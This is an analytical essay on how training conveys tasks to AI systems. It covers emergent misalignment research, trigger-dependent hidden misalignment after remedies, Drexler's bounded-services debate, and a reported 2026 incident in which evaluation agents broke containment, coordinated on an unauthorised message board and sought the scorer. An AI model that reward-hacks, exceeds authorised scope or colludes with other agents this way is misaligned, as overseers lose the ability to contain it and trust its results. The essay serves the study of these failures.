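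The training examples fit at least two behaviours, "give bad advice about cars" and "give harmful answers". Nothing in them penalises the second, just as nothing in the CoinRun levels penalised running right. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier evidence that models learn the general behaviour more easily than the narrow one. They tried several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run that learned the bad financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. No run did so by a meaningful margin.

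Researchers disagree about why the broad behaviour is so easy to learn. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one associated with "toxic" characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, the model already had a representation of villains, and the bad examples made it more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in open models to stories about villains and domination in web text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides the strongest causal evidence. Blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning reduced a model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions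 left it at 27.5%.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account. The farther the original model's representation of a test question lay from its average representation of the training questions, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, reduced misalignment by about half on average. The internal direction linked to misalignment was similar for medical and financial advice but almost unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the direction learned from insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse.

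These findings are evidence against the idea that every bad dataset strengthens the same representation of bad behaviour. They are compatible with a weaker claim, that a model has many such representations and the format of the data affects which of them training strengthens. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so the distance measure's predictions for a single question are probably less accurate. The language model's grades for harmfulness also agreed only moderately with human grades.

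For a developer predicting what a narrow dataset will do, both accounts imply that its effects will extend beyond its subject, but unevenly. Zhu and colleagues saw a harmless form of this when word-by-word German examples made a model translate literally from Chinese.

### Remedies that pass the usual tests

Emergent misalignment can appear easier to reverse than it is. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI removed it from a model trained on insecure code with 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with only 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then resisted attempts to make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They used a single 14-billion-parameter model,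 so this does not overturn the OpenAI result, but it shows that an unintended difference in the training data can make a model seem realigned.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the standard test questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. That format resembled the insecure code.

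| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, no special instructions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The models had learned from the harmless examples when to behave well. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples left the same kind of difference between prompts that resembled the harmful data and prompts that did not.

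Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad examples during training. Because the instruction accounts for the bad answers, the model learns less of a tendency to give them without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way on insecure code behaved normally by default. The misalignment came back when they were prompted to be evil, and to some degree even when the prompt was "You write secure code".

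Dubiński and colleagues found fewer hidden failures when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, for GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, mixing in examples of a model describing itself worked better than harmless data or inoculation. Neither method is a general solution, but even the imperfect remedies lower the rate of bad behaviour when a trigger is present.

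### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

All these cases contradict the common but unstated belief that training a system on an objective yields a system that satisfies it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) call this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. In their formal version, the trained system $\hat f$ has the lowest loss $\mathcal L$ that any function could achieve, averaged over all the situations it will encounter in use.

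They use a standard result from learning theory to divide the shortfall into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the best function of any kind, $f_\Theta$ the best one that the chosen network can compute, and $\tilde f$ the one that best fits the training data. Then

$$\mathcal L(\hat f) - \mathcal L(f^*) = \underbrace{\mathcal L(\hat f) - \mathcal L(\tilde f)}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{\mathcal L(\tilde f) - \mathcal L(f_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\mathcal L(f_\Theta) - \mathcal L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

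Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't compute every function, so a translation model may be too small to handle a hundred languages well. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample; a corpus of parliamentary debates, for example, contains few leaflets about children's fevers. Optimisation error arises because training rarely finds the parameters that fit the data best, and developers often stop training early.

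Suppose the four losses are 0.30 for $f^*$, 0.32 for $f_\Theta$, 0.40 for $\tilde f$ and 0.37 for $\hat f$. The approximation error is then 0.02, the estimation error is 0.08 and the optimisation error is −0.03, for a total of 0.07. The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be. A network that fits its training data slightly less closely may do better on new data, which is one reason for stopping training early. Maier and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because the total can't fall below zero and in practice never reaches it.

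They think estimation error matters most because it changes the training objective. Larger networks and longer training don't make up for training levels that never include a misplaced coin. They connect estimation error to underspecification because far more functions fit a finite sample than fit the whole range of real situations.

Every real system, including an excellent translator, violates this strict assumption, so a violation alone is no cause for alarm. The size of the shortfall is also a poor guide to where the errors fall. If a warning about aspirin occurs once in a million sentences, mistranslating it barely changes the average loss. The fifty image classifiers had nearly the same average accuracy but behaved differently on pixelated pictures.

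### What broader training changes

More varied training often leads to the intended behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. When training games lasted 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, and the agent kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step games played long enough to experience levels without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

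Broad pretraining also seems to help. D'Amour and colleagues compared the 50 ResNet-50 classifiers with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
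| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT was far more accurate on the difficult pictures. For objects in unusual settings, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers 51% of the time, compared with 25% for two copies of BiT. Some of the agreement between BiT copies is unsurprising, because they all started from the same pretrained network. BiT and ResNet-50 also differ in network size as well as training data. On pictures with altered contrast, the BiT copies differed from each other more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

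Part of the case for pretraining in language models comes from the translation experiments, where 32 sentence pairs were enough because the model had already learned what translation was. A few examples can pick out the intended task when it is the most familiar task that fits them. The studies of villain stories suggest that examples can also pick out an unwanted behaviour if the pretraining text made it familiar.

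### Tests that separate the candidates

An ordinary test set resembles the training data, so it can't distinguish behaviours that agree on such data. Telling them apart requires inputs on which they differ, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test for behaviour that training leaves undetermined. A stratified test scores groups separately, for instance translations about female and male doctors. A shifted test uses a different kind of input, such as medical leaflets for a system trained on news. A contrastive test changes one detail of the input and compares the outputs. For example, a tester could give a multilingual translator the same French sentence with a marker for German and then with a marker for English, to see whether it follows the marker or translates everything into English.

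Developers also have to run these tests on the network they intend to release. A good result for one seed is weak evidence about another, even if the data and code are identical. For fine-tuned language models, some test prompts should resemble the training examples in format and subject, because Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment on such prompts that the standard questions missed.

Each of these tests required someone to think of the alternative behaviour first. Langosco and colleagues built a wall the agent could pass through because they wondered whether it was heading for the wall. Dubiński and colleagues asked about a fishing trip because they had put the poison in the fish recipes themselves. A developer who trains on billions of web pages usually doesn't know which subjects to test.

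## What the translation case shows about the goals of advanced AI

Drexler's interest in translation came from a question about far more capable systems: whether people must define an AI system's goals formally before they can safely build it. His answer depends on an inference with four steps:

1. Translation systems stay on task, although nobody has given them a formal specification of translation.
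2. They do so because developers train and select them for translation, using data, objectives, limits and tests that convey the task.
3. Developers can build systems for many other useful tasks in the same way.
4. Developers can therefore build very capable AI for those tasks without waiting for anyone to formalise its goals.

The experiments support the claim about translation, with some reservations. Translation systems have copied their input, written in the wrong language and answered questions they should have translated. In each case, though, the direct result was only incorrect text.

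Drexler is more cautious about other tasks. He expects many, from driving cars to engineering a city's transport, to follow the same model, but leaves open which ones will. He accepts that tasks with broad effects still raise the classic problems of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He thinks systems trained to predict what people approve of could reduce some of those problems.

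This makes the inference an analogy, and how far it extends depends on which features of translation keep a translator on task. Transcribing recorded speech shares nearly all of them, since people have transcribed a great deal of speech and any listener can check the result. Setting a city's housing policy shares few of them, because nobody has a large collection of policies that everyone agrees were right, the results take years to appear, and residents disagree about what they want.

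### Curing cancer without doing harm

Drexler was answering a worry that predates his report. Soares (2015) described it in *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that studies the risks of very capable AI. He imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. The system would act on the goal its programmers gave it, even if that goal fit their intentions poorly.

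Soares explains the mechanism with a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training a program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. A more capable system would then act to maximise the happiness this program recognised. Soares objects that the system could best do this by building huge numbers of cheap mechanical figures that the program would recognise as happy.

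With 1,000 tonnes of material, for example, a system could make 20,000 smiling figures weighing 50 kilograms each, or 20 million weighing 50 grams each. The goal depends only on the number of smiles, not on the size of the figures or whether they have any feelings, so the system chooses whatever size gives the highest count. Adding rules one at a time doesn't help much. If programmers require real humans, the system could drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

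Soares presents this as a problem with simple formal goals, but Hibbard's recogniser would have learned to identify happiness from examples rather than a written definition, much as COMET learned translation quality from human ratings. An implicit specification can therefore fail in the same way as a formal one when a strong optimiser searches for whatever scores highest.

Soares points out that people can't write a rule for finding cats in a video but can train a program to find them. He suggests that AI systems might learn what people value in a similar way, instead of being given a better formula. He and Drexler agree that the goal has to come from data, but they differ over what to train. Soares considers a single system that rates possible future states of the world and acts to bring about the best one, whereas Drexler wants to avoid giving any system a task that broad.

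Drexler quotes the cancer example in his report and answers it. Biomedical research consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells and allocating money, and he expects separate AI systems to do them. One system might rank molecules by how well they should bind to a tumour protein. Chemists could test its predictions, and kidnapping people would not improve the ranking. Researchers, doctors, patients and regulators would still decide which experiments and treatments to allow. Drexler treats this oversight as part of the task because law and institutional rules already require much of it.

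This is a good answer to the example as Soares states it. People can rank molecules without a formula for human welfare, just as they ran hospitals without one before AI existed. But the people who divide up the work and approve the results now have to make the judgements about harm. Translation developers rely on bilingual readers in the same way, and their systems went wrong where those readers saw too little of the text. Drexler's arrangement depends on overseers understanding what they approve, and they will find this harder as research speeds up.

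### What the examples leave to the training method

Training also leaves open how a system will treat cases unlike its examples. Soares retells a parable about a classifier trained to find tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without tanks on a sunny one, so the program learned to measure brightness. It did very well on photographs held back from the same two days but badly on new ones.

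A set of examples about human welfare could have the same fault. If developers label scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering as bad, they may not think to include a mechanical figure that smiles. Soares would like a system to notice such gaps and ask about them, but doubts it would know which ones matter. It might ask about wind patterns for a week and altitude for another, and its developers might lose interest long before it asked whether people need brains.

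In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth went further and called alignment a problem of translation. He imagined software with a perfect model of every atom in the world. It could predict almost anything, but someone would still have to connect its model to human concepts such as "oak tree" before it could do what people asked. He argued that teaching these concepts by example makes the method of generalising part of the specification.

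If $D$ is the set of examples and $A$ is the training method, the finished system is $A(D)$. Changing $A$ can change the system's behaviour even if $D$ stays the same. The fifty image classifiers show this on a small scale, since they differed only in their random seeds. Llama-2 could learn to translate from 32 sentence pairs because its earlier training had made translating an easy way to fit them. The developers who wrote the pairs therefore specified only part of the task.

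Wentworth compares teaching by example to teaching English to Korean speakers by pointing to trees and saying "tree", without telling them that they are meant to learn the language. He thought more data alone was unlikely to give software human concepts. Language models have since acquired many of those concepts from text, which counts against his forecast. His logical point still holds, because developers depend on a method of generalising that they can't fully describe.

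Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that people could make AI systems slow and their actions reversible. He estimated this would eliminate about 95% of the problems, and hoped the resulting systems would help people design better ones. Wentworth expected most of the danger to lie in the remaining 5%, in failures too rare to appear in tests. He also thought people couldn't reliably correct a faulty translation dictionary by using the dictionary itself, since they would need another source of correct translations to find the errors.

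Shah answered that people would get such information by trying things, and could unplug the system if it went wrong. Translation developers work this way, releasing a system and repairing it when users complain about bad sentences. Whether the method carries over to advanced AI depends on whether people can notice and undo the first serious mistake. They can with a wrong pronoun, but may not be able to with a mistaken medical treatment that a patient has already received.

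### Knowing what people value and acting on it

By 2023 language models could answer many questions about right and wrong sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He read their earlier work as describing two problems: producing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI system to pursue high ratings from that function. He argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was well on the way to solving the first, because a program could describe an outcome to the model and ask whether it was good.

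Barnett emphasised that anyone could get GPT-4's judgements by asking. A system might understand people perfectly and still lie or stay silent, in which case its knowledge would be no use as a rating function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems never to understand them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what a person would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what the system prefers. Human wishes are complicated, so a developer has to get a lot of information into the system's preferences, and it isn't enough for the system to have that information in its predictions.

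The 2015 paper gives each of them some support. Soares writes that understanding a goal does not compel a system to pursue it, just as people who know that sex evolved for reproduction don't conclude that they should stop using contraceptives. The paper also has a section on the difficulty of specifying valuable goals, a difficulty Barnett thought language models had eased. Part of the dispute came from different uses of "human values". Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked, while some of his critics meant the conclusions people would reach after much more thought. Nobody can look up those conclusions, just as nobody can consult an ideal translator.

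One critic compared Barnett's proposal to a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. That program is short too, but it solves no part of alignment. Others replied that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model inside the system could have all the relevant context. This advantage is real, and it would help a cautious system check an ordinary plan.

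It helps much less if the system searches for outcomes that the model rates highly. The experiments on translation metrics show this problem on a small scale: MetricX rated a fluent invention above an awkward but accurate translation. A planner that compared millions of possible actions would have many more chances to find one that the model misjudges. A model can meet Barnett's standard, judgement about as good as a person's, on ordinary questions but fail to meet it on cases that another system has selected for their high ratings.

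Participants also discussed how to tell whether a model prefers something or only predicts it. One of them, Vojta Kovarik, said that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense. He thought the real question was whether this would remain true when the system had other aims, met new situations or came under stronger optimisation. This question is more useful because researchers can test it without first agreeing on what it means for a network to care. The results so far are mixed. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o became more willing to give bad advice, although its knowledge of bad advice was presumably unchanged.

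Drexler's argument relies on the same separation between knowledge and behaviour. A translator needs to know what a threat is to translate one, but it doesn't threaten people. If knowledge determined behaviour, a system with broad knowledge couldn't have a narrow task. Because it doesn't, a system that knows what people value may still not act on those values. In both cases, developers have to connect knowledge to behaviour through training, and Barnett's evidence concerns only the knowledge.

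A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, proposes a more modest aim. It argues that much of the safety people get from controlling an AI system's motivations will come from the system rejecting harmful options, which it can do without sharing people's long-term goals. The system only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters. Specifying this is closer to specifying a task than to specifying everything people value, but developers still have to convey, mostly through training, which actions count as going rogue.

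### Plans and the systems that make them

In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, Shah questioned whether training an AI service for a bounded task keeps it from making long plans. A service's parameters may be fixed when its developers release it, but if it has access to external memory, it can still write down a plan, record what happened and revise the plan. Shah thought the report had not answered the worry about systems that learn or plan while in use.

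Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem in the comments on Shah's summary. He asked what would prevent a bounded service from returning a plan to cure cancer that involved human extinction. A service that ran for an hour on one computer, wrote ten pages and stopped would be bounded in every sense that Drexler requires, but the effects of carrying out its plan would not be.

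Shah replied that the danger had moved "one level up", from the service to the plan it produced. He expected this to make the danger easier to handle, because people can read a plan and can ask for one that follows the sensible meaning of their request. He admitted he couldn't fully explain this intuition. Dai had already considered a human reviewer, and pointed out that someone in a hurry might stop requiring that people be able to understand the plans, and have the service write them for machines to carry out directly.

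Their exchange identifies a standard for checking the output that translation has and planning may lack. A bilingual reader can compare a translation with its source, which largely settles what the translation should contain. To check a plan, a reviewer has to predict what would happen if people followed it. The better the planner is relative to the reviewer, the less reliable that prediction becomes.

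Richard Ngo, who had discussed the report with Drexler, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He accepted that developers can often train services that are naturally bounded and focused only on the current job, but he doubted that this would hold for an overseer that assigns work to all the others.

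An overseer running a drug company's research, for example, might have to decide this month which laboratory to fund so that a treatment is ready in four years. It would need broad knowledge, skill at planning and a very long training task. If it had its own goal, it could use every service it controlled to pursue that goal. Ngo also expected companies to remove people from decisions they could no longer improve. A chief executive who always accepts an AI system's advice costs money and adds delay. The system that replaces the executive might receive an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

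Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building the overseer from bounded services as well. They would then disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with one trained as a whole. Ngo doubted it, because many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on unrelated knowledge. Translation is a mild example of the same problem. Splitting documents into sentences made the work easier to manage but made some pronouns impossible to translate correctly.

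### One model for many tasks

Drexler wrote before it was clear that a single language model could perform thousands of tasks. In another essay in 2023, Barnett used invented prices to illustrate the economic consequence. Suppose training a system from scratch costs \$1 trillion per task, so that automating ten tasks costs \$10 trillion. Now suppose instead that a general model costs \$999 billion to train and \$1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating the first task still costs \$1 trillion, but automating all ten costs only \$1.009 trillion.

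In the second case, specialised systems are versions of one general model. Barnett thought that translation might still run on a smaller and cheaper version, while a system doing a chief executive's job would gain little from being made smaller. He also noted that a fault in the general model could spread to every version of it. The comparison with the translation systems of 2016 is weaker in this case, because those systems had never learned to do anything else. An adapted model is specialised by a comparatively short period of extra training, or just by a prompt, and its other abilities remain available.

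Looking back on his report in the same year, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many services. He still thought his broader account fitted the facts. He wrote that fine-tuning, training on human feedback and prompts for limited tasks help to keep such models focused, although the focus is "flawed, but bounded".

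He also made larger concessions. Language models led him to think that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected and would likely be developed, though he saw little value in them. He said the new evidence about agents was far from reassuring, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate the worst of them. He said the model's goals depend heavily on how people prompt it.

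A language model that translates can fairly be called flawed but bounded. Some of the models that Cohere tested often answered a question instead of translating it, which left the user with an unwanted answer. The same model can also run commands on a computer, where it is less obvious what limits the flaw.

### How much the interface contributes

A translator's type, string → string, formally specifies what the system can do to the world, though it doesn't specify translation. A programmer can check that this specification holds by reading the ordinary software around the network. If that software only displays the output, no sentence the network produces can send an email or delete a file.

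An agent with tools may contain the very same network. The difference is a loop, in which the surrounding software treats part of each output as a command, carries it out and adds the result to the next input. If $h_t$ is the text so far, $f$ is the network and $E$ stands for whatever the commands return, then

$$a_t = f(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t\, a_t\, o_t,$$

where writing texts side by side means joining them. A translator computes $f(h_0)$ and stops. An agent may go round thousands of times, and each command can also change the systems it reaches. The growing text $h_t$ serves as the external memory that Shah was worried about, so a network with fixed parameters can make a plan and revise it.

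A text-only interface doesn't keep a translator on task. In Cohere's tests, injected instructions diverted DeepSeek V3 far more often than GPT-5, although both had this interface, so training must explain most of the difference. The interface does limit the harm that follows. A diverted translator gives its user the wrong text, while an agent diverted in the same way might send that user's files to a stranger.

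Repetition makes the difference larger. Suppose that one command in 10,000 goes beyond what the user authorised. For a job of 1,000 commands, the chance of at least one such command is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

A translator that spoils one sentence in 10,000 would satisfy nearly everybody. If AI agents made errors in their actions at the same rate, about 114 of 1,200 jobs would contain at least one error, given about 1,000 actions per job. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is too optimistic if agents can influence each other.

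The text interface is also a limited safeguard. Dai's planner has the type string → string, but its plan could do great harm if people or machines followed it. A translator is safer partly because readers seldom treat a translation as instructions and can usually attribute what it says to the source's author. The Polish leaflet about fever is an exception, since parents do act on it.

A system's real interface may also include channels missing from its formal description. Soares describes an experiment in which an algorithm searched for a circuit that would oscillate. In an abstract model of the circuit board, containing everything the designers considered relevant, it would have produced a self-contained oscillator. The designers had correctly described the channels they knew about, but on the real hardware the algorithm turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals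 from nearby machines.

The translation case supports two separate claims, that training can convey a task nobody has defined and that a narrow interface can limit the harm from misunderstandings. Drexler attributes a translator's focus to training and optimisation, which do explain its choice of text. But people could safely leave the task implicit largely because the system could do so little when it got the task wrong.

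### Agents outside their limits

The distinction was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The agents should have stayed inside an isolated environment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

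METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation would score them, and less to steal the answers. A translator under pressure to raise its score can only choose different words, whereas these agents could look for the scorer. They had a more explicit measure of success than most translators, and they broke a limit on how they could pursue it. That limit, staying inside the test environment, can be stated without a theory of human values, and most people would take it for granted even if nobody had written it down.

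The explanation in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes both reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by unintended means, and "difficult tasks without a safe exit". An agent that has no acceptable way to report that a task is too hard can keep trying until it exceeds its limits. A translator always has an exit, because it can return a poor translation and stop.

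The incident is weak evidence about how often agents misbehave in everyday work, because a test of hacking skill requires hacking. But it shows that giving an agent a bounded task is not enough to bound its behaviour. Each agent had a definite task in an environment meant to contain it, and the containment failed. The failure also spread from agent to agent, which the calculation leaves out because it assumes independent errors.

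On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on the new disclosures and on a process OpenAI was introducing for staff to report safety problems. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised.

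That is a failure of task focus in almost exactly Drexler's sense, in a system from one of the best-funded developers in the world. Tests revealed the failure before the model's public release. Inc. Russia has since reported a delay to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI has not confirmed any connection with the incidents.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state's attorney general alleges that the July attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, and that the company developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that OpenAI has strengthened its own safeguards. The number of incidents would be more informative alongside the number of test runs, because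 80 failures in a thousand runs and 80 in a hundred million would support different conclusions about how well training conveys a limit.

Drexler could fairly say that these were not the services he recommended. His 2019 report requires objectives that penalise effects outside the task, and he warned that the same technology could produce dangerous agents. His argument that people can get most of the benefits of advanced AI from bounded services may still be correct. But developers are building agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, because customers value completed work more than a text describing it. "Flawed, but bounded" was too optimistic a description of the agents that escaped.

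OpenAI has since given outside assessors access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the first four agreements. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models while they are still in training. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Any customer who reads both languages can check a translation, but only people with access to an agent's records can see which systems it reached while producing its answer.
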